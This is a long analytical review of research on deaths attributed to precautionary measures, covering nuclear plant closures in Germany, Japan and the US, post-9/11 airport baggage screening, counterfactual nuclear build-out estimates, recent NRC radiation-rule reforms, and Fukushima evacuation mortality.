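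Even within the sample, the count depends heavily on Sapporo, the only city from Hokkaido. Sapporo has about 2,000 freezing hours a year, while the cities around Tokyo have 43. About 1.9 million of the roughly 36 million people in the study live there, so it accounts for roughly 60% of their combined exposure to freezing weather. But people in Hokkaido are more likely to heat with kerosene or gas, so the price of electricity should matter less there. The effect of price persisted when the economists left out the northern regions, which is good evidence that the mechanism is real but does not make the total of 1,280 much more reliable.

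The closures caused only part of the price rises. Okinawa had no reactors, yet its prices rose by 14%, probably because oil was expensive in those years. The estimate of 1,280 deaths is based on the full rise, so the closures' share should be smaller. Subtracting all 14 points from the other regions' rises would be too much, though, since a company with working reactors would have bought less oil. The calculation may also understate the deaths, because it appears to apply the average yearly rise of 5.8% to each year separately, although the increases accumulated. The economists describe their figure as a minimum.

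The argument assumes that nothing else that raises deaths in freezing weather changed in the same cities at the same time as prices. After the accident, national and local governments urged people to save energy. Neidell and colleagues compare months within the same city and year, which removes the effect of any campaign that ran steadily all year, but not of one that intensified in the same winters in which prices jumped. They cite work by Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, who found that energy saving raised deaths in Japan, though mainly in hot weather. Smoke from the replacement power plants is another possible cause. The result held when Neidell and colleagues allowed for air pollution, and the additional deaths were from heart and circulatory disease, not lung disease. That pattern is consistent with cold as the cause, although polluted air can also damage the heart.

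The economists compare their total with a projection that radiation from Fukushima will eventually kill about 130 people, and conclude that higher prices killed more people than the accident did. But closing the other reactors could not have prevented those 130 deaths, because the accident had already happened. The deaths from higher prices should instead be compared with the deaths from future accidents that the closures prevented, and nobody knows that number. The conclusion also depends on which totals are compared. The paper reports 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015. Adding the radiation deaths gives 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 that the economists calculated for their cities. Only the extrapolated total of 4,500 is clearly larger.

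### Two American closures

Two smaller closures in the United States show how much the harm from closing reactors depends on the replacement fuel. After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators inspected American reactors more strictly, and in 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut two large nuclear plants. The economist Edson Severnini found in 2017 that coal plants in the region made up most of the lost power and that particle pollution rose in the counties around them. Babies born in the worst-affected places weighed less on average, and lower birth weight often goes with poorer health later. Birth weight is a useful measure because pregnancy is short, so researchers can match it to the months when pollution increased.

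Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman studied how closing the San Onofre plant in California affected electricity markets and emissions. The plant stopped abruptly in 2012 after its operators found damage in the steam generators. Gas plants within the state supplied most of the replacement power, which cost about $350 million more to generate in the first year. Carbon emissions rose too. The study did not examine health, but gas produces far less soot than coal, so there is little reason to expect an effect on babies like the one in Tennessee. Jarvis and colleagues later used Davis and Hausman's before-and-after method to study the German closures, which removed far more capacity.

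### Baggage checks and the roads

Before September 2001, American airports screened only about 5% of checked bags. Congress then required them to screen every bag by the end of 2002. At most airports, passengers had to check in, carry their luggage to a separate machine and wait there. Airports introduced the new checks at different times, and Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) used these differences in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* to estimate how many people the checks deterred from flying.

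Kennedy airport in New York, for example, began screening bags in late October 2002, and Atlanta began around the New Year. If passenger numbers at Kennedy fell relative to those at Atlanta in the last quarter of the year, the checks may have been the reason. But something else, such as building work, might have deterred passengers from using Kennedy that autumn. To rule this out, the economists looked at connecting passengers, who do not have their bags screened again but use the same terminals and board the same flights, so building work would have deterred them too.

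Screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6% at all airports and 9% at the fifty busiest, but did not reduce connecting traffic. On trips of less than 500 miles from the busiest airports, where driving is easiest, the drop was about 16%. The checks did not measurably change fares or the number of flights, so neither explains the result. Federal employees took over the screening of passengers themselves in the same year, but this made little difference to demand.

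A 6% drop is plausible, though large for a wait at a machine. The economists valued a traveller's time at about $25 an hour, so an extra half-hour would add nearly 4% to the cost of a typical trip, counting both the ticket and the time. Given how travellers usually respond to fares, that increase would deter about 6% of them. But no one had measured the actual delay, and a 15-minute delay would explain only half of the drop.

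Blalock and colleagues estimated road deaths in three steps. First, a 6.3% fall in demand in the last quarter of 2002 meant 3.2 million fewer trips. Second, an average trip involves boarding 2.7 planes, so there were about 8.6 million fewer boardings. Third, they assumed 15 more road deaths for every million boardings lost. This gives about 129 deaths, which they call a very rough figure.

The figure of 129 is probably too high. The first step in calculating it applies the full effect to all air travel in the last quarter of 2002, but 33 of the fifty busiest airports did not begin screening bags until late November or December. The figure is therefore an estimate for a quarter in which every airport screens bags from the first day.

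The rate of 15 deaths per million boardings also looks high. The median journey in their data covers about 600 miles per boarding, and American roads at the time had about 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. If every passenger who gave up flying had driven the whole way alone, a million lost boardings would have caused about 9 deaths. The actual number would be lower, because some of those people must have stayed at home or shared a car.

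### Fear of flying

The rate came from the same economists' separate work on how many extra road deaths resulted from travellers' response to the 9/11 attacks. In the later published version, *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) found 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001, after allowing for weather, long-run trends and other factors. The effect weakened over time, and they attribute up to 2,300 deaths to it in total. Another version of the abstract gives similar figures of 344 a month and about 2,170 in total.

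People driving instead of flying explains only some of these deaths. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer 2004), the first study of the subject, compared traffic deaths in the three months after the attacks with earlier years. It estimated that 353 people had died by avoiding planes, more than the number of passengers the hijackers had killed on the four flights. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan put the increase in traffic deaths over the same three months at 1,018, close to the 981 that 327 a month would give. But they found that most of the increase occurred on local roads, and that pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of it. Deaths caused by people driving instead of flying would mostly have occurred on highways. Blalock and colleagues likewise attribute only about 185 of the 327 monthly deaths to additional driving. Stress or distraction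 may account for some of the others.

There is also good evidence that driving played a part. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) compared regions and found that deaths rose most where driving had increased most. Driving had increased most where highways and cars were plentiful, and to a lesser extent near New York.

This casts further doubt on the estimate for baggage checks. A rate derived from the autumn of 2001 includes the effect of whatever made frightened people crash on local roads, and slow airport queues a year later would hardly have done the same.

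Writers often conflate the two studies. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that in the months after the attacks, deaths among people who drove instead of flying "dwarfed" the deaths in the attacks. He corrected "months" to "years" in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013), quoting as his source a book by John Mueller and Mark Stewart, who say that the extra screening caused 500 more road deaths a year and add up the cost over a decade. They cite the 2007 study for this, and Schneier's references also include the 2009 study.

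Neither study supports the claim. The 2007 study has no figure of 500 a year. Someone probably multiplied one quarter's 129 deaths by four, but Blalock and colleagues could not measure any effect after early 2003 and expected passengers to return as airports improved their equipment. The 2009 study has a larger total, but it concerns the public's response to the attacks, most of it before the baggage checks began. Even 2,300 deaths would be fewer than the nearly 3,000 in the attacks. The evidence suggests that the attacks led to as many as 2,300 road deaths through people's reactions, and that baggage checks may have led to about 100 more in their first full quarter.

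Some of the 2,300 deaths may have resulted from precaution rather than fear. Some security measures, such as telling passengers to arrive two hours early, began at every airport soon after the attacks and may have put people off flying. No one has separated out any deaths that resulted. The study of baggage checks cannot do this, because it compares airports that had a measure with airports that did not yet have it.

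### What the comparisons leave out

The studies differ in how close they get to an actual death.

| Study | What the researchers observed | What they took from elsewhere | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues, German closures | Power output and emission rates | Deaths per tonne of pollution | About 1,100 a year (2019 version) |
| Neidell and colleagues, Japanese closures | Prices, temperatures and deaths in 21 cities | For the national figure, the assumption that other places are similar | 1,280 in four years, or over 4,500 nationally |
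| Blalock and colleagues, baggage checks | Passenger numbers | Road deaths per lost boarding | About 129 in one quarter |
| Blalock and colleagues, response to the attacks | Road deaths | Nothing comparable | Up to 2,300 |

None of these studies could measure the benefit of the precaution, so in 2019 Jarvis and colleagues did a break-even analysis. They compared the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out to 2032, about $250 billion, with a high estimate of the cost of Fukushima, $750 billion. For the phase-out to pay for itself, Germany would have needed a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale within 21 years. They cite an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, which would put its chance at about 1% at most over the same 21 years.

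With the lower costs of the 2022 version, the break-even chance falls to between 10% and 25%, which is still far above 1%. Comparing lives leads to the same conclusion. If coal smoke killed 1,100 people a year, the closures would save lives on balance only if they prevented an accident that killed 10,000 people about once every nine years. Experts infer the odds of an accident from a handful of past ones, but those odds would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the verdict on Germany.

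The case against baggage checks is much weaker. A bomb on a plane would kill the people on board and, judging by 2001, frighten others into driving. If another attack on the scale of 2001 would kill about 5,300 people, including up to 2,300 on the roads, a measure that kills 129 people needs to lower the chance of such an attack by only about 2.4 percentage points to save lives on balance. It is unknown whether the checks did that. Blalock and colleagues say only that policymakers must weigh the harms against benefits that are difficult to measure.

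The studies also cover short periods, and people adapt. By the end of 2003 seven American airports had moved the baggage machines out of sight, so passengers just handed over their bags at the desk. Germany raised its target for renewable power in 2020 from 30% to 35% after deciding on the phase-out, and wind farms built to meet the higher target will have replaced some coal. Adaptation can also increase the harm, for example if companies build coal plants to replace the reactors and run them for decades. In Japan electricity stayed at least 10% more expensive than before the accident, so the deaths may have continued after 2014, unless households insulated their homes or bought better heaters. None of these studies can measure the effect of reactors that companies never built.

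Finally, each result depends on what replaced the reactors or flights. Trains would have been safer than cars for people avoiding airports, but few American cities had good train service. California's gas polluted the air less than Tennessee's coal. In Japan, Shikoku turned mainly to coal, the dirtiest fuel, and avoided the steepest price rises. Its people could better afford to heat their homes, but they probably breathed more smoke. The Japanese study counts deaths from cold but not from smoke, so coal would appear to be the safer replacement on that count alone.

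## Reconstructions of a world with more nuclear power

Germany and Japan shut existing reactors after Fukushima. Reactor construction had already slowed across much of the world after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and economists have tried to estimate how many lives the unbuilt reactors would have saved.

To make such an estimate, an analyst first projects how many reactors there would have been, either by extending the earlier trend or by using countries that kept building them as a model. She then decides which power stations the extra reactors would have replaced. Finally, she multiplies the electricity or pollution from those stations by the deaths or life-years lost per unit.

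For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 93% of the time produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe killed about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour. A reactor that replaced coal would therefore save about 200 lives a year, and a hundred of them running for 30 years would save about 600,000. Because the steps are multiplied together, a twofold error in each of the three can change the answer eightfold.

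### After Chernobyl

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After Chernobyl, each country added on average 0.301 fewer reactors per year than before. Multiplying this by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 missing reactors.

The economists used satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020 to estimate how nuclear plants affect air quality. Outside China, haze over the nearest city fell by about a fifth after a plant opened. They used published formulas to convert haze into fine-particle levels and those levels into life expectancy, then counted the people living in the area. They estimated that each extra plant would have saved 816,058 life-years, and 389 extra plants about 318 million. For the United States, they extended the earlier trend and estimated that 173 more reactors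 would have been built, saving 141 million life-years.

The estimate depends most on the assumption that the number of reactors would have kept growing at the old rate. Even if that assumption holds, the statistical margin of error on the slowdown is wide, from about 70 to 710 missing reactors, or 55 million to 580 million life-years. The economists also ran versions that allowed for national income or for each country's own trend, and these gave slowdowns about twice as large as the one behind their headline figure.

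The calculation also multiplies 816,058 life-years per plant by 389 reactors, even though a plant may contain several reactors. The United States has 93 reactors at 54 plants, or about 1.7 per plant. If the missing reactors had been grouped in the same way, the total would fall from 318 million life-years to about 185 million. The calculation also assigns the same benefit to a reactor that would have opened last year as to one that would have opened in 1987.

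One weakness of the American figure of 141 million life-years is that it depends on changes in the air around plants in other countries, because no new American plant opened between 2001 and 2020. A fall of a fifth in haze also seems large for one power station, since much haze comes from traffic, factories and farms. Makarin and colleagues say their estimates should not be taken literally, and offer them only to show that the harm to health was probably large.

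### After Three Mile Island

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, blame the Three Mile Island accident for the American slowdown. The permit dates support their view. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had been issuing about 11 construction permits a year, but it issued none between 1979 and 2012. When the accident happened, 94 reactors were already at some stage of construction, and 52 of them eventually opened. The number of operating reactors therefore kept rising until around the time of Chernobyl, even though hardly any new projects were starting.

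Poberejsky and Gex built a "synthetic" United States, a weighted average of other countries chosen to match the American reactor count before 1979. It kept adding four or five reactors a year and by 2020 had nearly 190 more than the real United States. These extra reactors are largely the same as the 173 in the Chernobyl study, so adding the two death tolls would be a mistake.

The choice of countries favours a high estimate. France, Japan and the Soviet Union kept building reactors and could serve as models. The economists argue against using Belgium, Spain and Sweden, which also stopped building, because the accident may have affected them too. That is possible, but those countries may have stopped for reasons that would have applied in America even without the accident, such as weak demand for electricity.

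The well-known estimate of 2.3 million avoidable deaths depends on the bolder assumption that reactors would have become about three times as powerful. New ones today produce around 1,250 megawatts, and Poberejsky and Gex project 4,000. They found that patents for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" collapsed after 1979, and that over the six decades or so they studied, each extra patent in a year was associated with about 7 more megawatts per new reactor. They estimated how many patents were missing and used that ratio to convert them into megawatts. However, that patent category mainly covers devices such as batteries powered by radioactive isotopes. Reactors and nuclear power plants have separate categories, and in the same analysis neither showed a clear relationship with the power of new reactors.

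The economists also report what would have happened if America had kept building reactors of the usual size. The table adds a slower path with half as many extra reactors, which roughly halves the effect because the reactors in the usual-size scenario replace only oil and coal. The last column replaces the economists' rate of 40 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide with Markandya and Wilkinson's, which comes to about 24.5.

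| American reactors after 1979 | Carbon dioxide avoided by 2020 | Deaths avoided, original rate | Deaths avoided, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building continues, reactors triple in power | 57 billion tonnes | 2.26 million | 1.4 million |
| Building continues, usual size | 31 billion tonnes | 1.23 million | 750,000 |
| Half as many extra reactors, usual size | 15 billion tonnes | 610,000 | 380,000 |

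The highest figure is six times the lowest. For comparison, the world emitted about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023. The carbon estimates are more reliable than the death estimates because they don't require a death rate, though they still depend on assumptions about how many reactors there would have been and what they would have replaced.

Counting deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide is a rough method, because fine particles cause most of the deaths. Gas emits over 40% as much carbon dioxide as coal but very little soot, so the method exaggerates the benefit of replacing gas. It may understate the benefit of replacing the coal plants of the 1980s, which were much dirtier than today's.

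### Why the closure studies are more reliable

The economists who studied Germany knew which reactors had closed and which other plants could replace them, and they modelled seven years. The long-run studies depend on assumptions about the reactors, their locations and the rest of the electricity system over four decades. They also lack a good comparison group. Makarin and colleagues compare the years before 1986 with the years after, so their estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed at the time, such as the collapse in oil prices that year.

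The two studies' estimates also differ. If each death from air pollution shortens a life by about ten years, a common rough figure, the 1.23 million deaths come to about 12 million life-years. Makarin and colleagues estimate 141 million from slightly fewer missing reactors.

Neither total subtracts deaths from accidents that the reactors that were never built might have caused. Another 389 reactors would nearly double the world's current number. Forecasts of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands, so even another accident on that scale would not cancel a benefit of several hundred thousand lives. Such an accident might well have stopped construction, though, and a projection of smooth growth leaves that out. But the slowdown also kept old reactors in service for longer. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the average reactor in democracies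 became nearly four years older relative to those elsewhere, and older designs have more accidents.

More nuclear power would probably have saved many lives, because coal was the main alternative for most of this period. But the evidence is far too weak to treat the estimates of 318 million life-years and 2.3 million deaths as measurements.

### Did safety rules cause the slowdown?

Both studies estimate what followed an accident rather than the effect of a precaution. New safety rules account for some of the missing reactors, but frightened voters, cautious investors or cheaper fuel account for others. In Italy, voters rejected nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as the most direct case of lost public confidence ending a nuclear programme.

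The case against the rules is strongest for plants that were already under construction. When a regulator changes a requirement halfway through, builders may have to tear out finished work while interest accumulates on their loans. Makarin and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, which found that licensing, regulatory delays and compulsory changes to existing designs contributed significantly to rising costs. The burden on plants already running looks smaller. They quote an estimate of $60 million a year for the average American plant, or less than half a cent per kilowatt-hour, compared with the roughly 16 cents that households pay.

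In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants. "Soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in if the reactor fails, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Safety rules also add to soft costs, because inspections and paperwork require supervisors. But builders caused many of their own problems. A public power company in Washington State tried to build five plants at once, on three sites and with three different reactor designs, and eventually defaulted on its bonds in what was then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

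Electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected when they ordered reactors in the early 1970s. About 40% of the American cancellations came before Three Mile Island, so the accident could not have caused them. Poberejsky and Gex reply that more came between 1979 and 1984, including most cancellations of reactors already under construction. This pattern is consistent with the accident having hurt an industry that was already in trouble.

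Later events are harder to blame on licensing. American Action Forum's *New NRC nuclear reactor licensing rule overview and implications* criticizes the old process because only two reactors became operational under it in nearly 40 years. Yet the NRC licensed 14 new reactors between 2012 and 2018, and companies finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. By then fracking had made gas cheap, electricity demand was flat, and a gas plant took about two years to build. Two more of the licensed reactors were under construction in South Carolina when their owners abandoned them in 2017, after long delays and cost overruns.

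Makarin and colleagues emphasise another cause, lobbying by the fossil-fuel industry. In the decade after Chernobyl, fossil-fuel companies' political donations rose by nearly half relative to those of other firms. These donations correlated with anti-nuclear votes in Congress only after the accident, especially when the vote was close. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to make more speeches against nuclear power, but not about health or clean air in general. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found that the slowdown in democracies was worse where fossil-fuel reserves were large.

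These are correlations, and a company may give money to politicians who are already moving toward its view. Lobbying and safety rules also overlap as explanations, since a coal company can hurt its nuclear rivals by supporting stricter rules. Still, the evidence makes it hard to treat the whole slowdown as a result of precaution. Nobody has worked out what share of it the rules caused. If they caused a third, about 400,000 of the 1.23 million American deaths would be attributable to them.

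### As low as reasonably achievable

Critics of nuclear regulation often single out a principle called ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". American law limits radiation doses to 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 millirem a year for workers. Most people receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. ALARA requires operators to keep reducing doses below the legal limits as far as is reasonable.

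The principle follows from the linear no-threshold model, according to which every dose adds risk in proportion to its size and no dose is completely safe:

Added risk of fatal cancer = dose × a constant

A dose of 100 rem adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. Under the linear model, 1 rem adds 0.05 points, or 1 chance in 2,000. People living near Three Mile Island received 1.7 millirem on average. If a million people received that dose, the model would predict about one extra death, among roughly 200,000 people who would die of cancer anyway. No study could detect an increase that small, so scientists still argue about small doses, and neither side can settle the matter by pointing to a lack of visible victims.

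The cost of ALARA depends on how "reasonably" is interpreted. If any dose does harm, there is always something left to reduce, and an inspector and an operator may disagree about when to stop. One way to decide is to limit spending per unit of dose avoided. The NRC's proposed new rule gives $5,200 per person-rem (one rem received by one person) as an example of a reasonable limit, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. At 1 death per 2,000 person-rem, that is about $10 million for each death prevented, close to what American regulators accept elsewhere. A plant that applied ALARA in this way would not be spending absurd sums on safety, but critics complain that some plants have had to spend much more.

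### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules within 18 months and to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. The Energy Department, which has its own reactors and laboratories, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. In July the NRC proposed to drop it too.

Most of the changes the NRC had finished by late 2026 were procedural. It had loosened the rules for licensing hearings, and in October it allowed companies to support applications with test data from government demonstration reactors. The agency called this the first major change to its reactor rules under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). In November it announced that its independent safety committee would concentrate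 on new designs and important safety questions, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported. The NRC had also finalized a new licensing route for reactors of any type in March, but that stemmed from a 2019 law.

The bigger changes were running late. In March officials said they would meet the deadline of 23 November. But the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), compiled in September from the agency's schedule, gave 17 February 2027 for the final radiation rule and 26 February for the main overhaul of reactor licensing.

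The proposed radiation rule would keep the dose limits for workers and the public, but it would allow higher doses in some cases and raise the limits for radioactive releases. It would replace ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") with a "graded approach", under which operators must take stronger measures as doses get closer to the limit. The industry's main complaint, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), is that "reasonable" is subjective and has led to demands that safety does not justify. The NRC considered clarifying the word instead, but decided that this would probably not end the disputes. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told McDermott (2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*) that companies designing small new reactors could move faster with clearer requirements.

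Supporters also doubt that the doses in question hurt anyone. Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech, said in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) that there is "really no evidence" of harm at the current limits. That is too strong, because a 2023 study by David Richardson and colleagues of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose, even among workers whose total dose was below about 10 rem. Other studies have found no clear effect in that range.

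The main worry about dropping ALARA is that doses will rise gradually towards the limits. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear sites could receive more radiation than they do now. The limits alone give workers weak protection. A worker who received the full 5 rem allowed each year for 30 years would accumulate 150 rem, which on the linear model adds about 7.5 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer. Hardly any workers come near that today, partly because of ALARA.

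How much the change would save is also unclear. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the NRC expects the new rule to be met automatically by plants that follow the present ones, which could keep their existing programmes. Nieh does not expect much to change at the large reactors already running. Any real saving would have to come from new plants, and a reactor takes about seven and a half years on average from the start of construction to commercial operation.

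## Patient records: evacuation and emergency vaccination

Evacuations and vaccination campaigns leave better evidence than decisions not to build reactors, because nobody can name the people who would have lived if companies had built more of them. Nursing homes, hospitals and clinics keep lists of the people they moved or injected, so researchers can find out which of those people died, when, and often of what. Researchers still have to estimate how the same people would have fared if they had not been moved or vaccinated.

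### Five nursing homes in Minamisoma

On 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of Fukushima Daiichi to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors or leave voluntarily. All eight nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma were in this outer ring, so they did not have to evacuate. They all evacuated anyway, because people feared the radiation and because food, petrol and medical supplies had stopped arriving.

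*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) uses records from five of the homes. The records cover 715 people admitted over the previous five years, 328 of whom were living there when the earthquake struck. Before the earthquake, about 15 residents died per 100 person-years (a person-year is one person living there for one year). Afterwards the rate was about 40, or 2.7 times as high, with a margin of error from 2.0 to 3.5. Of the 328, 75 died by the end of the study, about 47 more than the roughly 28 who would have died at the old rate.

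The homes differed widely. The risks in the table allow for residents' age, sex and need for care.

| Home | Residents on 11 March | Deaths afterwards | Risk of death compared with before | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 23 | 2.9 times | No heating, poor food supply, unsuitable vehicles, no government help |
| 2 | 50 | 12 | 2.4 times | As home 1, and residents had already fled the tsunami once |
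| 3 | 50 | 9 | 1.4 times | Heating and food, but unsuitable vehicles and no government help |
| 4 | 69 | 25 | 2.4 times | Heating, food, suitable vehicles and government help |
| 5 | 87 | 6 | 0.8 times | As home 4, with its own medical service and only one move |

Homes 1, 2 and 3 sent their residents 300 kilometres or more to places that were not ready for them. The residents slept on thin floor mattresses, and medical supplies stopped for three days. Home 5 moved its residents once, about 240 kilometres, and their death rate did not rise. Distance itself had no measurable effect on mortality. *Long-term observation of mortality among inpatients evacuated from psychiatric hospitals in Fukushima prefecture*, a separate study of 777 inpatients, found that those who travelled further survived longer, perhaps because distant hospitals still had staff and power.

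How well a home carried out the move therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. But home 4 had suitable vehicles and government help, and its death rate still more than doubled. Its residents were sicker than those at home 5, a rehabilitation centre, and home 4's president thought the journey had been harder on them. Home 5 also had only six deaths, so the data are compatible with its residents' risk of death after the move being anywhere between a third of what it was before and nearly double.

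Because every home evacuated, Nomura and colleagues could not separate the effect of the move from the effects of the earthquake, the cold and the missing supplies. *Public health after a nuclear disaster* describes a study of 1,215 care-facility residents that included a comparison group. Those who evacuated had 3.4 times the mortality risk of those who stayed. This is strong evidence against the move, though the homes that stayed open may have been less damaged to begin with.

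*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* compares the rushed evacuation with other possible responses, for 191 residents and 184 staff at three homes. It estimates that the residents lost 11,000 days of life expectancy in total because the evacuation was rushed, or about two months each. If everyone had waited until 20 June and then left in an orderly way, residents and staff would have lost a combined 27 days to radiation. Even with a dose of 100 millisieverts each, they would have lost only 5,800 days in total. By comparison, WHO's *Radiation* gives the average lifetime dose from the accident for adults in the prefecture as about 10 millisieverts or less.

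Waiting until June would have required three months of food, heating and staff, which the homes did not have. The result therefore supports sending supplies to the homes.

### Patients who died on the way

The government ordered everyone in the 20-kilometre zone to evacuate. *Evacuation Effect on Excess Mortality among Institutionalized Elderly* (Yasumura, 2014) reports that the zone's seven hospitals held 1,240 people. Most healthy residents had left by 13 March, but about 840 patients remained. Twelve died in transit and 50 soon after arriving. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 deaths immediately after evacuation from three hospitals and 17 more within three months. The two papers' counts overlap, so adding them would count some deaths twice.

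The worst case was Futaba Hospital, less than 5 kilometres from the plant. *Case study of medical evacuation before and after the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant accident* reports that its patients went first to an evacuation centre for healthy people and only later to other hospitals. Fifty had died by the end of March. Hospitals in the zone should have had evacuation plans and practised them, but only one of the four that the study counts had a plan. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* attributes the early deaths among inpatients, none of which involved excessive radiation, to conditions such as kidney failure and hypothermia after the move interrupted their care.

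Some patients died before they could be evacuated. *Importance of continuing health care before emergency hospital evacuation* describes one of them, an 86-year-old man with pneumonia who was also within 5 kilometres of the plant. As staff and supplies ran short, the hospital could not give him proper antibiotic treatment or keep his airway clear. The evacuation contributed to his death by drawing staff away, and the earthquake contributed by cutting off supplies.

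A planned transfer went much better, at least on the day. Igarashi, Tagami and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals*, followed 97 patients who travelled to a hospital 100 kilometres west of the reactors. The hospital received lists of patients in advance, put up triage tents and had a doctor on the bus. Nobody died or deteriorated on the way, but of the 86 patients the doctors could trace, 41 had died by the end of the year. Half the patients were 86 or older and most could not eat by mouth, so many would probably have died that year even if they had not been moved. Most had also already been moved at least once, in a less orderly way.

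Yasumura's figures for care institutions have a better baseline. The 34 institutions in the zone, with 1,770 residents, had 141 deaths in the year before the accident and 349 in the year after, an increase of 208. Mortality was three times the usual level in the first three months, 1.8 times in the next three and 1.4 times in the second half of the year. The early peak is consistent with the rushed move having caused most of the extra deaths, but it could also have occurred because the frailest residents died first.

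### What a certified death means

The most quoted figure for the evacuation's harm is Japan's count of "disaster-related deaths". Fukushima Prefecture's bulletin *ふくしま復興のあゆみ* (2026) gives the prefecture's latest total as 2,351, as of 1 May 2026. That is nearly twice the 2015 count used in the study of Japanese electricity prices.

Certification is a legal decision rather than a medical one. According to Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026), a bereaved family applies to the local government for condolence money, which is 5 million yen if the dead person was the main earner and 2.5 million yen otherwise. The family describes what happened and supplies medical certificates. Local officials or a committee then decide whether the disaster led to the death, for instance because the strain of living as an evacuee aggravated an illness. There are no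 national criteria, and Matsumoto and colleagues note that some committees have certified deaths without any medical evaluation. The count can also be too low, because nobody investigates a death unless a relative applies.

Ito, Sawano and colleagues (2024) examined 520 deaths in Minamisoma certified as disaster-related, in *Multiple relocation cases in disaster-related deaths after the Fukushima nuclear accident*. They had no hospital records and could not tell deaths caused by relocation from natural deaths. One of the dead was a woman in her nineties who moved ten times, had a stroke and died of heart failure 20 months after the disaster. Her death counts as disaster-related because of the evacuation and the stress. But the tsunami had wrecked her house, so she would have had to move even if no reactor had failed.

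The neighbouring prefectures of Iwate and Miyagi provide a rough counterfactual, since they suffered the same earthquake and a deadlier tsunami but did not have to empty whole towns because of radiation. Japan's Reconstruction Agency, in *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), lists 472 certified deaths in Iwate and 932 in Miyagi, about one for every ten people killed directly by the earthquake and tsunami. At that ratio, Fukushima's roughly 1,600 direct deaths would imply about 160 certified deaths, but it had more than 2,300. Certified deaths also tended to occur later in Fukushima, where 40% came more than a year after the disaster, compared with 7% in Iwate and 3% in Miyagi.

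This suggests that the nuclear accident played a part in roughly 2,000 of the deaths, but the evacuation order may not have caused all of them. Many people outside the zone fled on their own initiative, and others stayed but lost their doctors. Iwaki, a city mostly outside the evacuation zones, has 138 certified deaths. Committees may also have certified deaths more readily for families who could not go home.

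### Was relocation worth it?

Even a deadly evacuation can be justified if it prevents more harm than it does. The *J-value*, short for "judgement value", is one way to check. Philip Thomas, a British professor of risk management, developed it to compare the cost of a safety measure with the extra life expectancy it brings:

J = cost of the measure ÷ the most it is worth paying for the life expectancy gained

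The upper limit on spending comes from how people trade income against a longer life. If J is above 1, the measure costs more than it is worth.

Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017) applied the test to long-term relocation in *J-value assessment of relocation measures*. By their count, the Soviet authorities and their successors moved 335,000 people because of Chernobyl, about 115,000 in 1986 and 220,000 after 1990. According to South West Nuclear Hub's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*, moving people from Chernobyl was worthwhile if staying would have shortened their life expectancy by at least nine months. Relocation met the test for between 26% and 62% of the people moved in 1986 and for none of those moved after 1990. The test did not support the long-term relocation of 160,000 people at Fukushima. One of the researchers wrote for PolicyBristol that the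 move had added less than three months to their average life expectancy.

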